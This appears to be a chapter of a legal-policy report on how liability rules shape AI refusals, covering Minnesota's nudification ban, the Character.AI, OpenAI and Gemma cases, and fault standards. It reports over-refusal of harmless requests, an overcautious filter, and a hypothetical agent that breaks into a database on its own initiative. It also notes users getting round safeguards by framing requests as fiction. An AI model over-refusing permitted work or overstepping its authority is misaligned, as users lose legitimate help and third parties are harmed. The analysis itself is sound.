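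RefusalBench provides a rough check on how much the law affects refusals. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian models in refusals of harmless requests. The provider mattered far more. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, although the small number of models makes that estimate very uncertain. Amazon and Meta are subject to the same American law as Anthropic, but their models almost never refused.

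This is strong evidence that liability alone does not determine refusal rates, but weaker evidence that it has no effect. A Chinese company that sells access to its model in the United States may face American lawsuits too, so the location of a provider's head office is an imperfect guide to its legal risk. Providers may also respond differently to the same risk, and a new law could still make all of them more cautious.

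Providers' stated reasons do not show whether liability led them to add a filter. A company being sued has good reason to call a new filter a safety measure, and this may well be true, because the harms that lead to lawsuits are often those its safety staff already wanted to prevent. To isolate the effect of liability, researchers would need to test the same model, with its filters in place, before and after a lawsuit or new statute, and compare the change with the change at a provider that was not subject to it.

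## What AI companies have changed under lawsuits and new laws

A Minnesota law that took effect on August 1, 2026 came close to providing such a test. Because of the law, xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, changed its image generator for users in Minnesota, so researchers can compare the product before and after August 1, and inside and outside the state.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification

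The law, HF 1606, forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting people use it to "nudify" images. An image or video counts as nudified only if it has been altered to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belonged to that person (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

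The law borrows its definition of intimate parts from Minnesota's criminal code, which lists the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. So the ban can cover a picture most people would not call a nude. It does not cover tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from a human creator, such as ordinary photo-editing software.

Minnesota can seek up to $500,000 for each violation of its nudify ban, and victims can sue for damages. According to xAI's complaint, the law imposes strict liability (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

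If xAI earned 1 cent per edited image, as in the earlier threshold example, and expected to pay $500,000 for every violation, it would reject any request with more than a 1 in 50 million chance of producing a covered image. If the state penalized only one violation in a hundred, the threshold would rise to 1 in 500,000, which is still very cautious.

The campaign for the law began over images made with older tools. Three women told legislators in February 2026 that a man they had trusted had made fake sexual images of them. One had learned in June 2024 that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account, and that he had done the same to more than 80 other women.

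The problem became much more visible around the start of 2026, when people used a new Grok editing feature on X to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total may be too high. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* pointed out that the group did not examine the prompts and could not tell whether some of the original pictures were already sexual.

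Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 for the state's ban on AI nudification, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### xAI's challenge

On July 27, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison. It argued that the law was overbroad, meaning it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to the speech it can legitimately restrict. A court can strike down an overbroad law entirely, even though some of what it forbids is not constitutionally protected. The state responds to xAI's main objections in its memorandum.

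| xAI's objection | Minnesota's reply |
|---|---|
| The law covers images without any nudity | A swimmer chooses to appear in a brief swimsuit, but a clothed person whom a tool puts in one does not |
| It has no exception for political, artistic, medical or journalistic images | Parody is not realistic enough to count, and people can make other images without automatic tools |
| It covers images of consenting adults | Consenting adults can take real nude photographs |
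| It punishes companies that already forbid nudification | xAI can identify illegal uses but has failed to stop them |
| Other laws already forbid sharing such images | The harm begins when the tool makes the image, and many victims never learn who did it |

In several of these replies, the state concedes that people will lose some lawful images. One of xAI's examples was a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The state answered that someone could make it in Photoshop and that the law fully exempts satire. The Photoshop answer would be unnecessary if the exemption were certain to apply, and a company facing a $500,000 penalty is unlikely to rely on a court recognizing the image as satire.

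The reply about consent has a similar drawback. An adult performer who wants to use AI to edit pictures of herself would have to hire a photographer or learn to use editing software. She would lose less than sex workers did when advertising sites closed, and the state can reasonably argue that this loss is acceptable because a tool cannot easily check whether the person in a photograph has consented.

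xAI's own figures help the state show how much abuse there is. The company said that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material, and that 244 arrests had followed. It gave no comparable figures for the lawful images the ban would prevent. However, neither set of numbers shows what share of Grok's edits were harmful, and that share is central to an overbreadth claim.

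The state also argued that xAI has no free-speech interest of its own because its users create the images. Usually it is companies that argue that users create the content, when they seek immunity under Section 230. *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page in AI Challenge Watch's tracker of suits over state AI laws, lists only First Amendment claims in the case, so xAI did not test whether Section 230 covers Grok's images.

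Ellison's office added that xAI cannot represent its users because it bans the conduct at issue and has sued some users. If courts agree, users will have to bring their own cases. Few are likely to sue over a rejected edit, especially if the rejection notice doesn't mention the law.

### From the trial court to the appeals court

On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before it took effect. He noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill, which suggested that the company faced no immediate harm (Frank, 2026, *Order*). On August 18, the US Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge. The department took no position on suspending the law, but said the ban went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

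On September 4, Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law until the case ended. He again relied on xAI's delay and its failure to show harm that money could not repair, and found that the public interest strongly favoured the state. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. xAI gave notice of appeal the same day.

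On October 2, the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while the appeal proceeds (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is unclear whether the judges think the law is unconstitutional or only disagree with Frank about the harm to xAI.

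### What xAI changed in Minnesota

xAI said in its complaint that Minnesota's law banning "nudify" apps left it "no practical choice" but to restrict Grok's image editing (quoted in Engadget, *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps*). The company predicted that Minnesotans would lose satirical images, restored or animated family photographs, and other creative projects (MPR News, 2026). The state replied that the ban does not apply to restored family photographs. If so, any restriction on restoring them would come from xAI's caution or an imprecise filter.

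By early September, xAI had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added other location-based restrictions. It also reported that its moderation of image-editing prompts from the state had risen by more than 10 percent (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*).

Ticong's article does not identify the court filing that contains this figure, so its exact meaning is uncertain. The figure is unlikely to come from the declaration accompanying xAI's first injunction request, because xAI filed it on July 29, before the law took effect. The article also does not define moderation, which might include warnings or altered results as well as blocked requests.

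xAI would report the same 10 percent increase in blocked prompts whether the law mostly prevented harmful edits or mostly stopped lawful ones. Suppose that Grok used to block 5,000 editing prompts a month from Minnesotans. A 10 percent increase would mean 500 more blocked prompts. If 450 of those came from people trying to undress someone without consent, the law prevented nine harmful edits for every lawful one it stopped. If only 50 did, it stopped nine lawful edits for every harmful one it prevented.

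Some of the newly blocked prompts may also have been lawful before August but covered by the new ban, such as a request from a consenting adult. The statute itself causes that loss, and lawmakers could reduce it by adding an exception. Blocking a request that the statute allows, such as one to restore a grandmother's wedding photograph, is collateral censorship, and xAI could reduce it with a better filter.

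The number of prompts may matter too. News coverage could have led curious people and journalists to test Grok's limits, or led abusers to try other tools. To separate these effects, xAI could have reviewers compare random samples of blocked prompts from Minnesota and a neighbouring state, before and after August 1. If xAI lifts its restrictions while the appeals court's order keeps the law on hold, and blocking falls only in Minnesota, the law will be a much more convincing explanation.

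xAI also had other reasons to restrict nudification. Fortune (2026) reported that it had begun blocking some image edits by location in January, after a worldwide backlash. Besides the teenagers' suit over Grok's sexual images, it faces suits from families in Arkansas and a British member of parliament. Its parent company, SpaceX, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. The Minnesota law cannot explain changes that xAI made everywhere, but it probably explains restrictions that apply only in Minnesota.

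The ban had less effect on other companies. In August, a Minneapolis television station asked Grok to nudify a photograph the station had also used in tests in April, and Grok refused. Other sites that were easy to find still produced explicit images (FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*). A single photograph is weak evidence about Grok, but the other sites show that the ban has the same weakness that appeared after FOSTA. A company with a large legitimate business has reason to obey a new law, while a site that exists to nudify photographs may ignore it until the state finds the site's owner.

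### xAI's suits against its users

In July 2026, xAI sued a user in South Carolina, accusing him of using Grok to make sexual images from real photographs of adults and children. It has since begun suing users who it says got around Grok's safeguards.

These suits target the people who misused the model. If enough offenders expected to be caught, the suits could reduce misuse without restricting other users through more refusals. xAI can identify offenders more easily than most victims can, because it has the offenders' account records. Ellison's office told the court that more than half of victims do not know who made the images.

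Suits against users can only partly substitute for provider liability. Many offenders will be unable to pay, and others will be outside the reach of American courts. xAI also decides whom to sue, and has little reason to pursue a case that would reveal a flaw in its own safeguards. Any damages would compensate xAI for the breach of its terms, and the people in the pictures would still need to bring their own claims.

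### Character.AI and teenagers

The lawsuits against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented characters, led to a much larger withdrawal of service. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with one of the app's characters. Her claims included negligence and product liability, which makes sellers liable for defective products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for some of the claims and said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that its output was speech.

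Character.AI added more safety measures after the suit and introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024. In October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25, though they could still make videos and stories with its characters. In January 2026, the company agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

The change stopped every harmless conversation along with some that could have been dangerous. Teenagers could no longer practise a difficult conversation or improvise a fantasy story with a character. Standard measures of over-refusal would miss this loss because they count refused prompts, and these users could no longer send any.

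Character.AI faced pressure from regulators and legislators as well as from lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, California passed a law on them in October, and two US senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors the day before the company's announcement. Character.AI had kept open-ended chat for a year after Garcia sued, so her suit alone does not explain the timing. Minors made up less than 10 percent of its users, according to the company, so it could give them up and keep most of its business. Craigslist made a similar choice when it closed its personals section.

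### OpenAI after the Raine suit

OpenAI responded faster and more narrowly to a lawsuit over another teenager's death. Matthew and Maria Raine sued for negligence and defective design in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with their 16-year-old son, Adam, before he died that April. OpenAI has denied causing his death and argued that he violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

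OpenAI announced parental controls one week after the suit and introduced them at the end of September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI also announced a system to predict which users are under 18 and began using it widely in January 2026.

The Raines alleged that Adam had avoided some of ChatGPT's refusals by presenting his questions as research for a story. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with users under 18, even in creative writing. The rule removes this simple workaround, but it also affects a student writing a story about a friend's suicide.

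Adults whom the system mistakes for minors must either use a restricted model or give up some privacy by proving their age with a selfie or identity document. If the system misclassified 1 percent of 100 million adults, a million people would face that choice.

The timing suggests that the lawsuit at least hastened these changes. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the same federal inquiry as Character.AI, and it had a commercial use for age prediction. In October 2025, Altman said the company planned to allow erotica for verified adults, which it could not easily do without separating them from teenagers. Knowing users' ages more accurately could therefore lead OpenAI to refuse fewer requests from adults and more from everyone under 18.

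### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

Google made its change after a complaint from Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had not sued the company. In late October 2025, she wrote to Google that its Gemma model had invented a rape allegation against her and linked to news articles that did not support it. She called this defamation and demanded that Google shut the model down until it could control it.

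Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Google said Gemma was meant for developers and that it had seen non-developers using the site to ask factual questions. Developers could still use the model through a programming interface, and its weights remained available to download.

This change was an inconvenience for most developers. Teachers and hobbyists who could not write code lost an easy way to try the model, although they could still use Gemini, Google's main chatbot. The change did not require Google to correct the false statement, and people who already had a copy of Gemma could still use it to generate that statement.

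A senator can hold hearings and propose laws, so Google may have feared political trouble more than damages. Robby Starbuck, the activist who had settled with Meta, had also sued Google that month over false statements from its models, including Gemma. The order of events is good evidence that defamation complaints led Google to withdraw the model from the site, but it doesn't show how much of the pressure came from liability.

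### The shootings at Tumbler Ridge and Florida State

Lawsuits over two recent mass shootings concern more than whether ChatGPT should have refused to answer. The Florida State University suits concern both what ChatGPT told the accused gunman and what OpenAI should have noticed. The main accusation in the Tumbler Ridge suits is that OpenAI had identified a dangerous user and failed to tell the police.

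In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about violence. Staff discussed alerting Canadian police, but the company decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. A stricter refusal filter would not have addressed the families' complaint, because OpenAI had already banned the account.

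American negligence law generally supports OpenAI's argument in the Florida litigation that it had no duty to warn, since people usually have no duty to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. An exception applies when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who should recognize that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim.

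The comparison with therapists is partly sound, because people tell chatbots things they would tell few others. But a therapist has professional training and knows a limited number of patients, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and usually sees only text that might describe a plan, a novel or an angry fantasy. OpenAI also argues that it could not have foreseen the crime. That argument is weaker for Tumbler Ridge, where its staff had considered reporting the user, than for a conversation that nobody at the company had read.

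OpenAI also argues that free speech protects ChatGPT's answers. If courts agree, plaintiffs may have to meet the strict standards that apply when books and films are blamed for inspiring crimes. The *Garcia* ruling gives some support to the Florida widow who disputes this defence, but it came early in the case and does not bind other judges. Free speech is also a poor defence to a claim that a company should have called the police, because that claim does not depend on what the chatbot said.

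### What a duty to warn would change

OpenAI already reported some users to the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In August 2025 it said that human reviewers could do so if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. After the shooting, it told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would have reported the shooter's account under the new ones. The deaths, public anger and the prospect of Canadian legislation all came before most of the lawsuits, so liability was probably not the main cause of the change.

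A legal duty could push every provider further in this direction. Since very few users are planning an attack, even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100 million users are planning one. A system that detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others would flag 90 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones. Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes, but they would have to read private conversations, and a reviewer who feared a lawsuit would report doubtful cases.

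A mistaken report to the police also does more harm than a refusal. Someone whose question a model declines can often ask elsewhere, but a mistaken report can bring armed police to the home of a person in a mental health crisis. Undocumented migrants, sex workers and people who use illegal drugs have reason to fear the police even if they threaten nobody. If they stop asking a chatbot for advice, its refusal rate will not reflect that.

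These harms have to be weighed against the lives that a correct report could save. A single mass shooting can cause more harm than many unnecessary police visits, and a duty to report only specific, credible threats would produce far fewer mistakes than a duty to report all violent language. Reports are also of little use if the police cannot act on them, or if they receive so many that they miss the serious ones.

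The wording of the duty would determine how much monitoring it encouraged. If a provider were liable for threats it should have discovered, its safest course would be to scan every conversation. The EU and the United States have adopted narrower duties for other services. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety once they become aware of them. US law requires online services to report apparent child abuse material they know about, but does not require them to search for it. A similar rule for chatbots would avoid compulsory monitoring, but it would also give a provider a reason to have its staff read fewer flagged conversations, since it would have no duty to report a threat that nobody at the company had seen.

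## Who should be liable, for which harms and at what level of fault

The wording of a liability rule affects which requests a model refuses, much as the wording of a duty to report affects how closely a provider monitors its users. Lawmakers have to decide how much fault a victim must prove, which harms count, who in the supply chain pays, and what to do about harm that a criminal could have caused without the model.

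### One question under four standards of fault

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products give off a dangerous gas when mixed. The chatbot names a combination to avoid and explains how the gas harms people. Nearly everyone who asks wants to clean safely, and the labels on the bottles carry the same warning. One user later injures a neighbour with the gas, and the neighbour sues the chatbot's provider.

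If the law requires intent, a crime victim who sues a chatbot provider has to prove that the provider wanted people to use its chatbot for such crimes, or sold a product with hardly any other use. She would lose against the maker of any general-purpose chatbot, so the provider has no legal reason to make its chatbot refuse to help with them. The rule would still cover a company that sells an app for turning photographs of people into fake nudes.

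The Supreme Court adopted an intent standard for copyright in *Cox v. Sony* on March 25, 2026. Record companies had sued the internet provider Cox, citing more than 163,000 notices it had received about customers who shared pirated music. They argued that Cox kept repeat offenders for their subscription fees while it cut off customers who didn't pay their bills, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the test: a provider is liable for a customer's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement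 or sold a service tailored to it.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson objected to the test. Sotomayor wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability" (Axios, *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026). Her concern is reasonable, because Cox was able to disconnect customers and now has much less reason to do so when it receives notices. But disconnecting a customer also cuts off everyone else in the household, which is a severe form of over-blocking.

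The law firm Knobbe Martens writes in *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* that the ruling may have implications for generative AI. Those implications are limited because the ruling covers only copyright, and only a company's liability for what its customers do. A songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot reproduces could still argue that the provider itself copied them. State courts can also use a different standard for physical injuries.

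Under a standard of specific knowledge, the neighbour must show that the provider knew about this user's plan and helped anyway. She would lose if the user had asked only about cleaning products, but would have a much better case if he had described his plan in the chat and an employee had read it and done nothing.

The Supreme Court came close to this standard in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After an Islamic State attacker killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law against aiding terrorism. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their services, but the Court unanimously held that this was not enough to make them liable. The family had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack, and the platforms had treated the group's supporters like any other users. The Court left open whether a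 company could be liable if it provided unusual help or sold something especially dangerous.

A chatbot's help is less passive than a platform's, because it composes an answer for one user. That may make assistance easier to prove, but not knowledge. The harder issue is what counts as knowledge when software screens conversations. If a classifier rates a conversation as 70 percent likely to involve violence and no employee opens it, a court could decide either way on whether the provider knew. A statute that treated every such score as knowledge would push providers to block those conversations automatically. A statute that counted only what employees had read would discourage human review, as a narrow duty to report could.

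### Negligence when courts make mistakes

A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent. For a chatbot, the precaution is often a refusal, and the burden should include what legitimate users lose when their requests are refused.

In the earlier threshold example, an answer earned the provider 1 cent, gave others 9 cents of benefit and could lead to $10,000 of harm. If answering the question about cleaning products has a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing that harm, the expected harm is 5 cents. Refusing would avoid that but lose 10 cents of value, so the provider acts reasonably by answering, and the neighbour's claim should fail.

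A provider could be negligent, however, if it failed to guard against more dangerous requests. Henderson and colleagues describe one from OpenAI's early safety tests that asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home from basic kitchen supplies. Early versions of the model readily answered requests like this. The risk and possible harm are much greater, and few people have a legitimate need for the instructions.

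In theory, a negligence rule gives the provider the right incentive even though the provider earns only a tenth of the answer's value. A provider that takes reasonable care owes no damages, so it can answer the cleaning question without risking liability for the full $10,000. This is a large advantage over strict liability, but it depends on courts getting the standard of care right.

Suppose juries blame the provider in a quarter of the cases in which it acted reasonably. Its expected payment for the cleaning answer is then a quarter of 5 cents, or 1.25 cents. This is more than the 1 cent it earns, so it refuses to answer. It would answer if juries made this mistake in fewer than one case in five. Legal fees have a similar effect. If each injury led to a lawsuit that cost the provider $3,000 to win, the expected cost would be 1.5 cents per answer, and the provider would refuse even if it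 never lost in court.

In May 2025, a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, an early test of negligence. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarize a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Riehl checked the claim, found that it was false and never published it. The judge held that Walters had suffered no damage and that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about its mistakes.

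Walters could not show negligence. OpenAI had evidence of its efforts to reduce errors, and he could not identify a precaution that a careful company would have taken and OpenAI had not. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes was careless in itself, but the judge replied that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability. Walters also could not meet the higher standard of fault that applies to public figures.

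OpenAI's safety work therefore helped it in court, despite the fear that such work only creates evidence for plaintiffs. But the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI, because the only person who read the accusation did not believe it. Someone who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's accusation would have a stronger claim.

Under the simplest form of strict liability, the neighbour wins by proving that the answer caused her injury. The provider expects to pay 5 cents for an answer that earns it 1 cent, so it refuses to answer anyone. Strict liability for products is usually narrower because the victim must also prove a defect, and an accurate warning about cleaning products is hard to call defective. The result then depends largely on how a court defines a defect in a model, and a definition based on reasonable alternatives would be close to negligence.

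### Which harms should count

A legislature can set different standards of liability for different harms. The case for strict liability is strongest for catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, because a harmful answer could lead to thousands of deaths and few users need the information.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued for treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes blasting with explosives. The developer would then be strictly liable, which means liable for the resulting harm however careful it had been. Negligence cases tend to focus on whether a company omitted a specific precaution. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to find precautions that no court knows about, or to decide that a model is too dangerous to release.

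Ordinary damages cannot give a company enough incentive to prevent the worst disasters, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for them. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a danger of catastrophe, even if the company was not malicious or reckless.

Suppose a weak safeguard creates a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $100 million accident, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Damages for the accident cost the provider $1 million a year on average. The catastrophe adds $100 million a year in expected harm, but the provider would go bankrupt and pay almost none of it. A court could make up the difference by adding $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, because a 1 in 100 chance of paying $10 billion also costs $100 million a year on average.

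The calculation is sound, but courts would struggle to use it. Nobody has good data on the chance of a catastrophe, and an estimate ten times too high would make the punitive award ten times too large. The award in this example is also a hundred times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy the Constitution. Compulsory insurance, which Weil also supports, would be easier to administer, but it too would cover only part of a trillion-dollar loss.

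The argument for strict liability is weaker for ordinary speech, where the harm is smaller and many more people lose out when a model refuses. The Constitution also limits strict liability for speech. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not make publishers liable for defamation without fault, at least on matters of public concern. It also barred punitive damages in such cases unless the plaintiff proves knowing or reckless falsehood, as public figures must. Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability for model output, and prefer rules that encourage specific technical improvements.

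Liability for a short list of grave harms is therefore better than liability for every unlawful use, but it does not prevent over-blocking by itself. FOSTA's list was short, and Craigslist still closed its dating pages. Minnesota's nudification law is more precise, but its heavy penalties give xAI a strong reason to block images near the legal line. Rules about catastrophic misuse could also lead providers to block harmless biology questions. Anthropic's first filter for Fable 5 blocked such questions even though no such rule was in place.

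Some senators have considered limiting a new federal duty to the most serious cases. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A regulator can act before anyone is injured, which matters when no court could compensate the victims afterwards. A duty limited to those cases would leave the neighbour in the chemistry example to rely on ordinary tort law.

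### Developer, deployer, fine-tuner or user

A user who commits a crime should be the first to pay for the harm. If the user cannot pay, the best party to hold liable is usually the company that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

Suppose the neighbour's attacker used a chemistry tutoring app built on another company's model. If the app's owner had told the model to treat every user as a qualified chemist without checking their qualifications, the owner could have prevented the harm more easily than the provider. If the model gave dangerous instructions despite the owner's reasonable restrictions, the provider was better able to fix the problem. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that this responsibility is hard to divide among developers, data suppliers, deployers and users.

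How courts divide damages matters as much as whom they hold liable. Suppose a jury finds the attacker 90 percent responsible for $1 million of harm and the provider 10 percent responsible. If each pays only its own share, the provider owes $100,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $1 million from the provider, which will probably never recover the attacker's share. This protects victims when the attacker can't pay, but it makes the provider's expected payment ten times larger and gives it a much stronger reason to refuse requests.

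Downloadable weights make prevention harder. Henderson and Lemley doubt that licences can make up for this (*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2024). A licence usually depends on copyright, which probably doesn't protect model weights. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so someone who receives a copy from a third party may not be bound.

The licence for Stable Diffusion, an open image model, prohibited uses such as harassment. But when Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no model developer had sued the people who used open models to make sexual images without consent. San Francisco's city attorney had instead sued the operators of websites that made such images. Henderson and Lemley would rather rely on statutes that separate good uses from bad ones than on private licence terms.

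Making open-weight developers strictly liable for everything users do would probably stop many of them from publishing. They often earn nothing from an additional copy, so even a tiny risk of liability could outweigh their gain. Users would then lose the models' legitimate uses, including private medical questions and research that a hosted service might refuse. A negligence rule focused on the release could be less demanding. Courts could consider whether the developer tested the model for grave dangers and how much it added to what existing open models could already do. Anyone who retrains a model to help criminals would be responsible for that change.

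Even under a careful release rule, a developer could reasonably decide to release a model on the evidence available, and criminals could later find a dangerous use nobody had foreseen. The victims would then have to rely on compensation from the user or fine-tuner, who may have no money, or from the public.

An AI agent can harm someone even if its user never asked for anything illegal. For example, an agent asked to collect public statistics might break into a database to get them. Collateral censorship is less of a concern here, since a ban on breaking into databases doesn't stop anyone from speaking or reading, but overcautious agents could still refuse legitimate security tests.

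Several members of Congress have proposed rules for such cases. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

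A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this an ambitious liability regime. If "unintended" means that the user did not ask for the act, the rule would cover the agent that broke into a database on its own initiative, but not a break-in that a hacker ordered. Stricter liability is sensible for acts the user did not ask for, because the provider controls how the agent behaves and there may be no guilty user to sue.

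### What the model added, and how much to pay

The neighbour must also prove that the chatbot's answer caused her injury. The provider will reply that her attacker could have found the same information on a bottle's label or through a search engine. This defence is strong for the question about cleaning products. It is weaker if the model found an obscure fact, combined scattered sources into a plan, or corrected the attacker's mistakes, because a model can add to the danger even if every fact is public.

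Courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 100 people plan similar attacks, and 40 would succeed using a search engine but 50 succeed using a chatbot. The chatbot caused 10 of the 50 injuries, so the chance that it caused any given victim's injury is 20 percent. No victim can meet the standard, so the provider pays nothing.

If the chatbot instead raised the number of successful attacks from 40 to 90, it caused 50 of the 90 injuries, or about 56 percent. Every victim could now win, and the provider would pay for all 90 injuries. Damages in proportion to the added risk would avoid both errors. The provider would pay 20 percent of each victim's loss in the first situation and 56 percent in the second.

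Developers can estimate this added risk by giving two similar groups the same task, with one group using a model and the other only the internet. But results from testing 2025 models may not hold for a 2026 model, and laboratory volunteers differ from criminals. For most individual cases, a simpler rule may have to suffice, with no liability for an accurate answer that an ordinary user could easily have found elsewhere. That rule would protect the cleaning answer but not detailed help that made an attack noticeably easier.

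A cap on damages could also reduce over-refusal. In the threshold example, limiting the payment to $1,000 gave the provider the right incentive but left the victim $9,000 short. A cap is easiest to justify for lawful, useful answers with small risks. It would be dangerous for catastrophic misuse, where bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. Lawmakers could cap only fines and punitive damages, which would protect compensation for victims while reducing the threat of enormous penalties.

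### The EU's revised product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a directive from 1985, now counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

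Under the directive, people can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they did not use for work. They cannot claim for damage to reputation, invasion of privacy, discrimination or purely financial loss, and companies cannot claim at all. The publishers in the Munich case about Google's AI Overviews therefore cannot use it. National fault-based law still covers many of the excluded claims.

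Several of its rules favour victims. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the injury. The new directive also removes member states' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items at €70 million or more.

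The directive makes a company that supplies a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. This could cover a provider whose model a deployer builds into an app. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a business that builds it into its own product can be liable for its defects. The exemption protects a volunteer who shares a small model, but may not protect a company that publishes weights to promote its paid services.

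The directive treats software, but not information, as a product, so it is unclear how it will apply to a chatbot's answers. In *Krone* (2021), a reader suffered a skin reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. A provider could likewise argue that wrong answers do not make its chatbot defective. This argument is weaker for an AI system, because its main function is to produce the answers, but the Court has not decided the point.

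If the Court treats answers as information, the directive will do little to make providers liable for them or to increase refusals. If it treats unsafe answers as evidence of a defective system, the neighbour's claim will depend on how much safety the public can expect. People probably expect a chatbot to warn them about cleaning products, and most would not expect it to give instructions for making a poison.

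The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims with fault-based claims. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had influenced the AI's output. Victims would still have had to prove the fault itself, so the proposal was much less strict than critics of AI liability often suggested.

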